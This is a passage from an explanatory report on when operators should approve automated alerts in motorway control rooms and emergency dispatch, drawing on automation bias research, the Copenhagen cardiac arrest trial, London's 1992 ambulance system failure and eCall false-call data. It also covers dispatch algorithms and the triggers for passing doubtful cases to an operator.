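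English practice on closing lanes seems to conflict with the English evidence. About 95% of the radar's alerts are true, which is above the 90% in the table, yet National Highways leaves the decision to show the red X to the operator. One explanation is that C is higher than 300. An operator can reopen a lane within a minute, but cannot undo a collision between two drivers merging because of a false alert.

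A better explanation may be that 95% is the wrong value for p. It is the chance that a vehicle has stopped, but the decision to close a lane depends on the chance that a vehicle has stopped *in that lane*. Most of the verified stops in the 2023 test were in emergency areas, where drivers are supposed to stop. Unless the radar can very reliably tell these stops from stops in a lane, many automatic closures would be for vehicles outside the closed lane. An authority should estimate p separately for each action.

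On railways, the harm from a missed detection and the harm from a false alarm can be much more unequal. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) points out that a missed person on the track will probably die, while a false alarm may only make the train brake and run late. L is close to V because a train that waits for approval may hit the person first. C is small by comparison, although hard braking can injure standing passengers. Braking should therefore be automatic even when many alerts are false.

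### How people treat true and false alerts

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, raises f, while distrust of the machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, lowers h.

A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, summarised in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), found automation bias in experts and novices alike and concluded that training alone does not prevent it. Most of that research involved older, rule-based automation, but the pattern continues with learned models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions marked as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. In many control rooms, rejecting an alert probably also takes more effort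 than accepting it, since accepting takes one click and rejecting it properly means finding a camera, turning it and looking.

The most relevant recent experiment on how often people follow wrong advice and reject correct advice is *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). It compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Each participant identified a target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Members of the public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of cases and cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

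These rates are much lower than the f of 0.3 in the example, but they do not transfer directly to a control room. The participants had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, so they had something to compare it with, whereas an operator normally sees the alert first. The survey also took only about 12 minutes, while an operator may handle alerts for an entire shift. The cadets were volunteers, and the comparison cannot show that their training caused the difference. Still, the result weakens the assumption that people mostly err by trusting machines too much. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting a correct identification by the ship's combat system.

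Researchers have not settled whether time pressure makes automation bias worse. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of doctors who read tissue samples, the effect may depend on the task. The paper adds that bias also appears when people have only one thing to do, perhaps because checking the machine is difficult. Giving operators more time may therefore not lower f if they have no good way to check.

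A bigger problem for the approval cost rule is that h and f change with p. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with a machine that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An operator who has confirmed 19 alerts in a row has little reason to check the twentieth carefully. As the detector improves, the approver's performance may move towards the bottom row of the earlier table, where approval is worthwhile only if C exceeds 3,800.

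When a detector raises too many false alerts, the person approving them rejects true alerts along with the false ones, or never gets to them. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) collects figures on alert fatigue from other fields. In hospitals, 85% to 99.4% of alarms are invalid, a single intensive care bed can produce 350 alarms a day, and staff respond measurably more slowly to real events as a result. Computer security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day and cannot deal with 67% of them, although those numbers come from a company that sells a remedy.

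Per-decision approval thus tends to work worst when the detector is very good, because people stop checking it, or very bad, because they stop responding to it. Supervised automation has a similar weakness, since someone watching a system that hardly ever fails can lose track of what it is doing. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in chemical plants, where operators who have been disengaged for long periods suddenly become essential when an alarm sounds.

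Neither form of oversight helps much with incidents the detector misses, because there is no alert to approve or cancel. Automation bias can make these cases worse, since people who rely on alerts may stop checking the cameras for anything else.

### American control rooms that switched the alarms off

Road operators have already experienced the case where p is low. *A Complete Review of Incident Detection Algorithms & Their Deployment* (Parkany and Xie, 2005) reports a survey of American traffic control rooms from the summer of 2001, which received 24 usable replies. Half of the respondents were dissatisfied with their incident detection systems. Some control rooms had stopped using their algorithms because of false alarms and because detection was so slow that someone had usually reported the incident already. They had gone back to watching cameras and taking reports from witnesses.

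These were written rules and statistical methods that mostly used data from sensors in the road to detect the effects of an incident. Some users of the "California" family of algorithms complained of detection rates below 50%, while other control rooms said their own algorithms detected 95–98% of incidents in two to three minutes. These figures are staff reports that nobody checked against reviewed video.

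A larger survey a few years later, reported in Williams and Guin's *Traffic Management Center Use of Incident Detection Algorithms* (2007), questioned people who made or influenced decisions at such centres. 70% of respondents thought their existing ways of finding incidents were already insufficient, and another 20% expected them to become so. Yet of the 32 control rooms that took part, only 17 had installed a detection algorithm. Four of those had it fully working, four used it partly, seven had disabled it and two ignored its alarms. Respondents ranked false alarms as the main reason for the disuse, ahead of difficult calibration and low detection rates. On average, they would accept no more than ten false alarms a day.

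For the nine control rooms that had disabled or ignored their algorithms, h was effectively zero, so they lost every true alarm along with the false ones. An authority that requires approval for large numbers of poor alerts should expect a similar result. It should therefore compare automatic action with no action, since that may be the real alternative.

One Illinois control room in the 2001 survey used HIOCC, the queue detection rule behind England's MIDAS. It reported 20–30% false alarms, a need for constant recalibration, and detection times of five to ten minutes. Because MIDAS lowers speed limits without an operator's approval, a false alarm there briefly slows traffic but doesn't distract operators. False alerts that did go to operators in England caused the same trouble as in the United States. Caltrans' *Preliminary Investigation*, a literature review for California's transport department,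 quotes a 2008 paper saying that false alerts in England had "added unnecessarily to the workload of control room operators".

The surveys are about 20 years old and are weak evidence of the quality of current detectors. A radar with 5% false alerts is a different product from the detectors in use then. *Detection technology testbed on I-475*, by Guin, Hunter and colleagues, reports an evaluation of video detection in Georgia between 2017 and 2020, in which filters and confidence values could remove most of the non-critical alarms. The surveys are still good evidence of how control rooms behave when the alerts are bad.

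### The Copenhagen trial

The best direct evidence on approval comes from emergency calls. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* reports that up to 25% of cardiac arrests go unrecognised in the first call. Recognising them quickly matters because the operator can then tell the caller how to start chest compressions.

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested whether a machine-learning model could help dispatchers recognize cardiac arrest. From September 2018 to December 2019, the model processed 169,049 calls to Copenhagen's emergency medical service and estimated, second by second, the chance that the patient was in cardiac arrest. Whenever it detected a suspected arrest, the software randomly either showed the operator an alert or hid it. Operators, who were nurses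 and paramedics, were to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician immediately if they accepted an alert. They were free to ignore it, so the trial tested per-decision approval under real conditions.

Over all calls, the model recognised 85.0% of 1,110 confirmed cardiac arrests, while the operators recognised 77.5%. But showing operators the model's alerts made little difference. Among the confirmed arrests that the model flagged, operators recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they did not, a gap that could easily be chance (P = 0.15). In both groups they took 1.7 minutes on average to recognise an arrest, although the model had raised its alert about 20 seconds earlier.

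The trial had little room to show an improvement. The researchers chose its size to detect a gain of ten percentage points, but operators without alerts recognised 90.5% of the flagged cases, so the largest possible gain was 9.5 points. The arrests that the model flagged were evidently easier for people to recognise too. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly two points worse to seven points better, so a modest benefit remains possible. Operators did not simply follow the alerts, since they failed to recognise 22 arrests while an alert about each was on the screen.

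In the rule, h was about 0.93, though most of that came from the operators' own listening. The share f is harder to establish. About 82% of the alerts were false (4,283 across both groups), and operators still sent the full emergency response to 64.5% of the patients in those calls. Half of the false alerts were hidden from operators, so the 64.5% does not measure how often an alert misled them. Many of the callers were probably describing another emergency that needed the same response.

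That matters for C, because acting on a false alert causes no extra trip if the ambulance was going anyway. Blomberg and colleagues calculated what would have happened if operators had obeyed every alert. They would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more full responses, raising the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%. That is about 28 extra responses for each extra arrest recognised, not counting the 20 seconds saved on the others. So even with only 18% of alerts true, automatic action would have been better if recognising one more arrest was worth more than 28 needless trips. This is quite plausible for a condition that kills within minutes, but it depends on how busy the ambulances are. Recognition is also only the first step, and operators began giving instructions for chest compressions in only about 65% of the calls where they saw an alert.

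The researchers suggest that more training might persuade operators to follow the alerts. Explaining the alerts might also help, since *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that the Copenhagen tool gave no reasons for them. But explanations could also persuade operators to follow alerts that are wrong. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people accept more of an AI's recommendations whether or not they were correct. Explanations with this effect raise both h and f.

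### Can a human check make a bad system acceptable?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that requiring human approval can do harm. He examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms and found that, on the available evidence, people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. As a result, the policies make algorithms seem safe without making them any better, because an agency criticised for using an unreliable algorithm can reply that a person checks every decision. When an error gets through, the person at the screen takes the blame instead of the agency that bought the system and the company that sold it.

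Green would instead put the burden on institutions by requiring an agency to justify using the algorithm, show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the system. Green also told the Financial Times that overseers have tight schedules and many cases to get through (Ford School, 2025).

England's radar in 2022 fits this argument. Operators were meant to catch its false alerts, but bursts of alerts overwhelmed them when their checks were most needed. If the authority had been required to prove beforehand that operators could keep up, it might have delayed the launch.

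The usual reply is that people notice things that sensors and software do not. Green acknowledges some evidence for this from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screened reports of child abuse overrode many of the wrong risk scores that their software gave them. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of British air traffic control, provides further evidence. Controllers in the study had learned which warnings of possible collisions to doubt, and one spoke of having to "get good at weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". According to *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers do this by learning from colleagues which unusual situations a tool handles badly, understanding roughly how it works, and comparing it with their other tools. They are also trained never to rely on tools alone.

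This is believable, but it is mostly the controllers' own account, and neither study measures how many false warnings they accepted or how many true ones they dismissed. Someone with serious automation bias might describe their work in the same way. Controllers also have long training and several independent sources of information. *Automating the loop in traffic incident management on highway* (Cercola, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes less favourable conditions on Italian motorways. Staff there work long, tiring shifts with a 600-page manual that often does not fit the situation. They handle similar incidents differently depending on their experience, so h and f depend on who is on duty.

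Cercola and colleagues propose software that uses a large language model to recommend a sequence of actions, such as calling the police and closing a lane. The version they found more reliable combines the language model with a calculation based on thousands of past incidents, which favours actions that are quick and that operators have often taken before. This would make responses more consistent. However, the calculation doesn't include the harm done by a wrong closure, so the operator would still have to judge that. Operators may also find it hard to disagree with a recommendation they recognise as the usual response.

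Green's claim that people cannot do the job of oversight is weaker for motorways than for courts and welfare offices. Judges and welfare officers, who are prominent examples in debates about government algorithms, often see much the same file as the software and may never learn whether a decision was right. A motorway operator can turn a camera and see within seconds whether a car is there. The other flaw Green identifies, false reassurance, is as much a concern on motorways as anywhere, because a control room can have an approval button without anyone knowing how well the people who press it perform.

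### When approval adds protection

The approver must have information that the detector lacks. Someone who sees only "stopped vehicle, lane 1" cannot separate true alerts from false ones, so h and f will be about equal. Approval then adds delay without making the decision more accurate, so it is never the best choice. The system should act at once if the action is worth taking on an average alert, and should not act otherwise. A working camera or a phone call can give the approver the missing information. If the camera is broken, approval loses most of its value, even if the step remains on the screen.

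The action must also be one that can wait. Long diversions, full closures and the release of a scarce crew are good candidates for approval, because a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse and a minute's delay does little harm. They may also require choosing between competing interests, such as which of two towns gets the diverted lorries, which a better detector could not settle. A warning sign that an operator can clear seconds later does not need prior approval unless the alerts are very poor.

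The control room's design can improve the approver's performance. If the camera turns to the right place automatically, rejecting a false alert takes no more effort than accepting it, which removes the obstacle in the labelling experiment. The control room could also show operators the picture and ask what they see before revealing the detector's result, as in the West Point experiment. This takes a few extra seconds, so it is better suited to approving a road closure than to sending help for a cardiac arrest.

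An authority can measure h and f in the same way that it tests a detector, by comparing operators' decisions with ground truth. But a good detector produces few false alerts, so measuring f can take a long time. Estimating an f of about 0.3 to within ten percentage points takes around 80 false alerts, and if only 5% of alerts are false, that means waiting for about 1,600 alerts. Replaying recorded false alerts would be quicker, but operators who know they are being tested will probably look more carefully than usual. Mixing the recordings into ordinary shifts avoids this problem, provided that approving one cannot change a real sign or send a real crew.

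## Sending crews and ambulances automatically

An operator can clear a mistaken warning sign with a click, but a crew sent to the wrong place can't answer other calls until it is free again. Dispatch software therefore has to weigh the current call against possible future ones. It also needs more information than software that controls warning signs, including where every vehicle is and what its crew is doing.

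### From a report to a crew on the road

The work has six steps, and either a person or software can do each of them.

The first step is to merge duplicate reports. In *Impacts of the eCall System in Finland*, Mesimäki, Sintonen and colleagues (2026) found from call centre records that an ordinary road accident in Finland produces 1.5 emergency notifications on average, and one that also sets off a car's emergency call system produces 2.2. Software can treat two reports as one incident if they are close in time and place. If the limits are too tight, two ambulances go to one crash, and if they are too loose, a second crash half a mile further on gets no ambulance.

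The next item is the location, including the carriageway. A crew that joins a motorway on the wrong side may have to drive to the next junction and back. Finnish operators told Mesimäki and colleagues that ramps and lanes on ring roads are hard to identify and that positions estimated from phone masts can be kilometres off. As a result, they said, they sometimes send units in different directions to search.

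The third step is to assess severity. Operators usually ask scripted questions, with each answer determining the next question. *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* (Guigues, Kleywegt and Nascimento, 2026) describes two widely used scripts that sort emergencies into 30 to 40 types of complaint, each with 4 to 17 subtypes that determine the urgency and the kind of crew. The fourth step is to choose a unit. Depending on the patient, a basic ambulance 10 minutes away may be better or worse than an advanced one 20 minutes away. The fifth step is to send the crew its instructions and confirm that it has received them.

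The last step, revising the choice, matters because forecasts change during the journey. Lin, Long and Nguyen (2026), in *Selective Ambulance Dispatch Under Contextual Travel-Time Uncertainty*, simulated an incident in Hong Kong using Google's live travel predictions. At the time of the call, the predicted journeys from two depots were 712 and 802 seconds. The simulated trips took 932 and 792 seconds, so the ambulance predicted to arrive first would have arrived second. Lin and colleagues propose sending a second ambulance when a learned model finds a plausible traffic pattern in which the second would beat the first by more than a set margin. Always sending two would be simpler, but the second ambulance would then be unavailable for the next call.

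Few services automate all six steps. According to *Electric ambulances*, a computerised triage system in the Dutch province of Utrecht helps call takers decide whether to send an ambulance and which type to send. A separate team of people then picks the vehicle.

### The nearest crew, or cover for the next call

Most services send the nearest free crew to an urgent call. This rule is easy to explain and quick to apply, but *Multi-criteria assignment problems for optimising the emergency medical services (EMS)* notes that researchers proved in 1972 that it is not always best.

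An invented example shows why. Crew A is six minutes from a patient and crew B is eight. Crew A can also reach a busy district in five minutes, while any other crew would need 15. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the district will need an ambulance while A is away. Sending A saves two minutes now but adds an expected 0.3 × 10 = 3 minutes to the later response, so B should go. Urgency can reverse this. Guigues and colleagues count each minute of waiting on an urgent call four times as heavily as on a non-urgent one. If the present call is urgent and the next one would not be, the two minutes saved count as eight, against three, and A should go. If both are urgent, the three minutes count as 12, against eight, and B should go.

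Software needs a general measure of cover to make this comparison across a whole city. One that Guigues and colleagues describe, from a 2007 paper by Andersson and Värbrand, is called preparedness. For each zone:

Preparedness = (1 ÷ λ) × Σ (γ ÷ t)

Here λ is the zone's demand, t is each free ambulance's travel time to the zone, and γ is a weight that makes the nearest ambulances count most. With equal weights of 1, a zone with a demand of 2 and ambulances 5 and 10 minutes away scores (0.2 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.15. If the nearer ambulance leaves, the score falls to 0.05. Andersson and Värbrand's rule still sends the nearest ambulance to the most urgent calls. For other calls, it considers every ambulance that can arrive within a time limit and sends the one whose departure least reduces the score of the worst-covered zone.

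How much this helps depends on the target. Jagtenberg, Bhulai and van der Mei (2016), in *Dynamic ambulance dispatching*, tested a rule of this kind on one region. It cut late arrivals by 18% but raised the average response time by 37%. They do not claim the rule is preferable in practice. A service that reports only its late arrivals would look better under this rule, while many patients who used to get help early would wait until just before the time limit. That trade-off is bad for patients in cardiac arrest. Lin and colleagues cite a survival model in which 49% of patients live if resuscitation starts immediately and 22% if it starts four minutes later.

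Computing power is no longer the obstacle to dispatching ambulances automatically. Guigues and colleagues developed a method that weighs present response times, waiting calls and future cover. With 16 ambulances, it needs four days of preparatory calculation and then takes about four thousandths of a second per decision. In simulations using call records from Rio de Janeiro, it kept the fleet more evenly available than existing policies did.

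These methods all depend on correct information about the fleet and the patients. *Two-Tiered Ambulance Dispatch and Redeployment considering Patient Severity Classification Errors* describes a policy that allows for some patients being wrongly classified, and it did better than simpler dispatch in simulations based on data from Seoul. In 1992, London's ambulance service made no allowance for mistakes in its information.

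### London, October and November 1992

The London Ambulance Service served 6.8 million residents and received 2,000 to 2,500 calls a day. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes how staff had handled these calls on paper. A call taker wrote the details on a form and found the place in a map book. A conveyor belt carried the form to a colleague, who checked for duplicate calls and passed it to the allocator for that part of London. The allocator chose an ambulance using notes of each one's location, and a dispatcher telephoned or radioed the crew. The national standard allowed three minutes for all of this.

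Managers wanted to go from paper to near-complete automation in one step. The new system would track vehicles by radio and propose an ambulance for most calls, leaving only the most complex cases to a human allocator. No other British emergency service had gone so far. Under the software's written rules, if it found an ambulance within 11 minutes of the incident, the call taker could accept the proposal and send the ambulance.

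Call takers formally approved each of the system's proposals, but they had little basis for rejecting one because they had no independent knowledge of where the ambulances were. The inquiry also observed that the design left no room for questioning the system, since regular attempts to second-guess it would have impaired its performance.

The software needed near-perfect information but did not receive it. During months of partial use in 1992, an error in a formula made it lose every 53rd vehicle. Radio messages failed in black spots and at shift changes, when many crews logged on at once. Some crews pressed the wrong status button or took a different vehicle from the one assigned. These mismatches produced exception messages, which someone had to resolve by hand. Staff coped because each allocator worked with a radio operator and a dispatcher, kept paper copies, and could override a bad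 proposal.

At 7 a.m. on 26 October, managers removed those protections. They rearranged the control room, separated the allocators from the radio operators, and merged London's three divisions into one. They also dropped the paper records, told staff to use only the computer's allocations, and kept voice contact with crews to a minimum. The service knew of 81 outstanding faults and had classed two of them as causing severe degradation. The software worked just as it had the week before, but people could no longer easily correct it.

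Calls were few at first and staff kept up. As the day got busier, the errors began to feed each other:

1. The system had wrong positions or statuses for more and more vehicles, so it sent several ambulances to some incidents and distant ones to others.
2. Fewer ambulances appeared to be free, so the software searched further afield, and the longer distances took longer to calculate.
3. Exception messages arrived faster than staff could clear them. Uncleared messages generated more messages, slowed the system, and scrolled off the top of the screen.
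4. Calls that crews had already answered went back on the waiting list, because the system had not received the right sequence of status reports.
5. People who had waited too long rang again. Staff failed to recognise some of these calls as duplicates, and the average ringing time peaked at about ten minutes.
6. Frustrated crews were more likely to skip buttons or take another vehicle, which made the information worse still.

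At one stage staff cleared the whole exception queue to speed up the system, which probably left more patients without an ambulance. The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss* says that some calls disappeared and some ambulances took several hours to arrive.

Such a loop can grow quickly. If every ten calls lead to three repeat calls, and those lead to more at the same rate, the centre has to answer 10 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 14, calls for every ten emergencies. With eight repeat calls for every ten, it has to answer 50. These rates are invented, but the inquiry's counts fit the pattern. Crews carried fewer patients on both days than on an average October day, although managers blamed unusually high demand. Most of the extra calls were duplicates or came from people asking where their ambulance was.

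On the afternoon of 27 October the service went back to computerised call taking with printed forms, and staff chose which ambulances to send. That worked reasonably well until shortly after 2 a.m. on 4 November, when the system locked up. Three weeks earlier a programmer had left in some code that used a little memory each time an ambulance was sent out and never released that memory. The backup server did not take over, because the supplier had set it up for the paperless system and nobody had tested it with the version that used printers. Staff listened to the voice tapes to make sure they had lost no calls, then carried on with paper and telephones.

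The total crash did much less harm than the slow failure in October, when the computer kept running. The crash came at a quiet hour, and the staff had a manual method they knew. The inquiry noted that no coroner's court had found that a late ambulance caused a death, although that is a narrow test of harm. It still recommended automation, with tested backups and in steps, each proven before the next began. It expected this to take up to four years, and wanted software that could cope with an occasional wrong vehicle position.

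### eCall: the car calls and a person decides

eCall automates only the report, whether a crash or the SOS button sets it off. The car sends its position, type and identification number along with the voice call, and an operator decides whether to send anybody.

Most of these calls are false, though the share depends heavily on who or what started the call.

| Calls counted | Number | False |
|---|---|---|
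| Finland, April 2021 to September 2025 | 19,886 | 80.6% |
| – known to be automatic | 2,905 | 55.3% |
| – known to be manual | 14,024 | 94.0% |
| – passed on by a carmaker's service centre | 1,616 | 1.9% |
| 15 countries, 2024 | 356,746 | 85% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | – | about two thirds |

The Finnish figures come from Mesimäki and colleagues. The total for 15 countries comes from *10 years of eCall in the EU* (2025), by the European Emergency Number Association (EENA). The British estimate comes from the RAC Foundation's *Two thirds of eCall activations are false alarms* (2025), which puts the false share at about three quarters for manual calls and a third for automatic ones. Countries probably count false calls differently. EENA's data lists all 18 of Malta's eCalls as real and 98.3% of Portugal's 15,626 as false. Common causes of false calls include drivers misusing the button, system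 faults, and demonstrations at car dealerships, according to the RAC Foundation's *Spoiler Alert* (2025).

False eCalls take up little of Finnish operators' time. They last about 40 seconds each, a total of six or seven minutes a day nationwide, and the operators Mesimäki and colleagues interviewed did not yet see them as a problem. False eCalls affect rescue crews more. If nobody in the car answers, the operator passes the case on, and a crew goes to look unless it can rule out an emergency. One crew searched a busy city street for a car that was driving normally.

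The crews said that almost all the eCalls they had attended were false. This seems to contradict the records, in which nearly every eCall that led to a dispatch counts as valid. The two probably differ because the study counts a call as valid if the call centre classified it as a task. A silent call that an operator passes on can therefore count as valid even if the crew finds nothing, so the true share of false calls may be higher than 80.6%. However, the interviewed crews received only ten to a few dozen eCalls a year, so their impression is based on few cases.

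Service centres run for carmakers filter calls well. They supplied 8% of Finland's eCalls but 45% of those that led to a dispatch. However, the 1.9% counts only calls the centres passed on, so it does not show how many real emergencies they rejected. The extra stage can also cause delay.

EENA objects to waiting for somebody to verify a crash before sending help. eCall is most valuable when the occupants cannot speak, and it is redundant if the call centre waits for a second caller to confirm the crash. But sending an ambulance to every silent call would be expensive. A sensible compromise is to treat silence differently depending on how the call began. About 45% of automatic Finnish eCalls were valid, close to the 46% threshold for sending an ambulance without approval under the previous section's illustrative values. Only 6% of manual eCalls were valid, so silence after an airbag has gone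 off is a much better reason to send a crew than silence after somebody has pressed a button.

The measured benefit is still small. The European Commission has estimated that eCall could speed up emergency response by 40% in towns and 50% in the countryside, and reduce road deaths by 4%. Mesimäki and colleagues calculated that automatic eCall saved one life in Finland from 2019 to 2023, though the Finnish transport agency Traficom adds that they could not identify a specific accident where it did so. Someone else usually reports a serious crash soon afterwards, and only one Finnish car or van in eight had eCall in 2025. Mesimäki and colleagues expect about ten lives to be saved by 2035. They also mention a rough Swedish comparison that found no clear difference in response times between automatic and ordinary reports.

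### Predicting injuries from the crash

A car could in principle report how badly its occupants are likely to be hurt. *Interobserver variability in preclinical assessment of collision variables following traffic accidents* notes that ordinary eCall does not do this, because it sends no medical or occupant data. The German team behind the paper is developing a tool to predict injuries from seating position, seat belts, the direction and energy of the impact, the class of vehicle and the airbags. It uses logistic regression, a statistical method that turns a weighted sum of these inputs into a probability. Cars can measure most of the inputs but do not yet collect them all, so for now rescuers enter them by hand at the scene, and the tool cannot help decide whom to send.

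Any such predictor makes two kinds of error. Under-triage means treating a severely injured person as a minor case, and over-triage means the reverse. Suppose 50 of 1,000 automatic crash calls involve a severe injury, and a predictor flags 80% of those and 15% of the rest. It flags 40 severe cases and about 143 minor ones, and misses ten severe cases. Under-triage is 20%. Over-triage is 15% of all minor cases but 78% of all flagged cases, so a buyer needs to know which figure the supplier is quoting. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the ten missed cases but would also send more helicopters unnecessarily.

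Japan uses injury prediction to help dispatch its doctor helicopters, which carry a physician to the scene. Normally, a fire department operator judges from an emergency call whether a helicopter is necessary, often using a list of keywords, and a dispatch commander orders the flight, according to *Validity and risk factor analysis for helicopter emergency medical services in Japan*. D-Call Net, in full operation since 2018, adds a faster alert from equipped cars. The cars send crash data, software estimates the chance of death or serious injury, and the fire service and the helicopter's hospital receive the estimate at about the same time. People still decide whether to send the helicopter. The network's promoters estimate that a doctor can begin treatment about 17 minutes sooner when everything works, but this figure does not measure the effect on survival.

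Doctor helicopter services already accept some over-triage, launching early and sometimes turning back. At the hospital in Gifu, about 10% of the 4,252 operations recorded from 2011 to 2020 ended in cancellation.

### Phones that report crashes

Smartphones have brought automatic crash calls to people whose cars lack them. *8 Things Your iPhone Does As You Flip Your Car* (West, 2026) explains that an iPhone can detect a serious crash and call the American emergency number with its coordinates. The phone first sounds an alarm and counts down, so its owner can cancel the call. As with eCall, an operator decides what to send.

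Apple's crash detection feature arrived in autumn 2022, and by that winter skiers' falls were setting it off. According to press reports at the time, a fire department in Nagano, Japan, traced 134 of its 919 emergency calls over about five weeks to false crash detections, mostly on ski slopes. The call centre in Summit County, Colorado, a skiing area, reported 185 automatic calls in little more than a week. Apple adjusted the detection software in updates that winter. The counts show that a detector that works well on the road can fail elsewhere, but they are poor evidence of how often phones make false calls today, because they describe the first version of the feature in places where it was likely to do badly.

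### AI triage, language models and drones

"Algorithm-aided dispatch" can mean a learned model or just a standard list of questions, and *Modeling IN out-of-hospital emergency medical services*, a 2026 review, warns that ambulance staff and researchers may understand the phrase differently. Software that estimates urgency has existed for years. *Evaluation of an algorithm for estimating a patient's life threat risk* describes how researchers used data Yokohama collected in 2008 and 2009 to evaluate a formula for the risk to a caller's life.

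There is still little evidence from live use to support newer AI in dispatch, which EU law classes as high-risk. The Copenhagen trial tested alerts on live calls and found no clear gain in recognising cardiac arrest. The 2026 methods from Guigues and colleagues and from Lin and colleagues were tested in simulations and replays of old calls, which cannot show how crews and operators would react to them. London's software also looked convincing as a design before it failed in use. Language models have so far been used for safer work. Some American call centres use AI voice agents to answer their non-emergency lines, and the Italian motorway tool described earlier recommends actions to an operator.

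Drones are better candidates for automatic launch, because a needless flight occupies no crew and the camera can show whether there was a crash. Police in Chula Vista, California, have flown drones to emergency calls since 2018, but a person decides when to launch. The Florida drone in the testing section searched for crashes only while already in the air. An automatic launch would still need clear airspace and a charged drone within a few miles, and each false alert would use battery charge that the next incident might need.

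### What a false trip costs the next caller

If ten crews handle 100 real jobs a day, each lasting an hour, they are busy for 100 of the 240 crew-hours available, or 42% of the time. If software also sends a crew to each of the 86 daily false alerts from the invented camera network in the testing section, at 20 minutes a trip, that adds nearly 29 hours, and the crews are busy 54% of the time.

It may seem that 46% free time leaves plenty of room, but calls come at random and sometimes bunch together. The Erlang loss formula, which engineers devised for telephone lines, gives the chance that a new call finds every crew busy:

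B = (aᶜ ÷ c!) ÷ (1 + a + a²÷2! + … + aᶜ÷c!)

Here c is the number of crews and a is the average number needed at once, which is 4.17 without the false trips and 5.36 with them. The formula assumes that a neighbouring service takes any call that comes in when no crew is free.

| | No false trips | 20-minute false trips | False trips cancelled after 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time busy | 42% | 54% | 43% |
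| Crews free on average | 5.8 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| Calls that find no crew free | 0.7% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| The same, with 50% more calls and alerts | 5% | 12% | 6% |

The false trips raise the crews' workload by less than a third, but they nearly quadruple the number of real calls that come in when no crew is free, from 0.7 to 2.6 a day. Crews also take longer to reach the other calls. If free crews are scattered at random, the distance to the nearest one is roughly proportional to one over the square root of their number, so journeys become about 12% longer, and a ten-minute trip takes just over 11 minutes.

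The last column shows why a cancellable first dispatch is often a sound compromise. The software sends a crew at once, and an operator uses the next two minutes to turn a camera or speak to the people in the car. If the road is clear, the operator calls the crew back. In the invented network, crews reach each of the 17 real incidents two minutes sooner, a total of 34 minutes, but drive for 172 minutes in response to false alerts. That is about five minutes of driving for each minute gained, which is worthwhile if somebody may be bleeding to death but not if a car has a flat tyre.

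It works only if the crew stays available in the meantime. Guigues and colleagues note that a service can redirect an ambulance that is already on its way to another emergency. But in London's software, once an allocator had clicked on an ambulance, nobody else could assign it, even if it had not moved. The crew must also receive the cancellation, and somebody must make the check promptly, or the two minutes become 20.

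Emergency driving creates risks from the first minute. Finnish rescue workers described motorists who brake hard or swerve when they notice a fire engine behind them. Crews could drive normally until an operator confirms the incident, which would lose some of the time saved by automatic dispatch but avoid running red lights for a false alarm. The operator should cancel only on evidence that the scene is clear, such as a camera picture or a driver who says the button was pressed by mistake. If nobody answers the call, the operator should not treat this as evidence, because the driver may be unconscious.

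## Passing uncertain cases to an operator

Escalation means passing doubtful cases from the automatic system to an operator while the software handles the clear ones. An operator can recall a crew from a false alarm only if the case arrives promptly with enough information to judge it. How well this works depends on how many doubtful cases arrive at once. In December 2025, driverless taxis in San Francisco sent requests for help faster than their remote staff could answer, and some waited in the road.

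### What should trigger escalation

Low confidence is the most obvious reason to pass an alert to an operator. Many learned detectors give each alert a confidence score, and the software escalates alerts that score too low. A fixed rule such as HIOCC produces no score, so engineers need a substitute, like the number of consecutive checks that met the condition.

Disagreement between sensors can reveal errors that a confidence score doesn't show. If radar reports a stopped vehicle and camera software reports an empty lane, one of them is wrong, even if both reports have high confidence scores. But if a camera is facing away from the lane, the software should treat the lack of a detection from it as missing evidence.

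Unfamiliar situations need their own trigger because a learned model can give a wrong answer with high confidence when the input is unlike its training data. A model trained on cars and lorries has no category for loose pigs and may classify them as something else with a high score. Engineers can measure how much an image differs from the training images, though such measures are imperfect. They can also list conditions with little training data, such as snow or a new roadworks layout, and set the system to escalate any alert that occurs in them.

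A high-cost action, such as closing a lane or sending the last free ambulance, should go to an operator whatever the score.

The last trigger is an unusual number of alerts. Fifty alerts in five minutes from a road that normally produces two may come from a faulty sensor or from a real event across the whole area. In both cases somebody should review the alerts together, so the software should group all 50 into one case. This trigger can reduce the operators' workload, while the others add to it and tend to occur together. Heavy snow, for example, lowers scores, obscures the view of cameras before it affects radar, and makes every scene look unfamiliar.

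### Setting the confidence threshold

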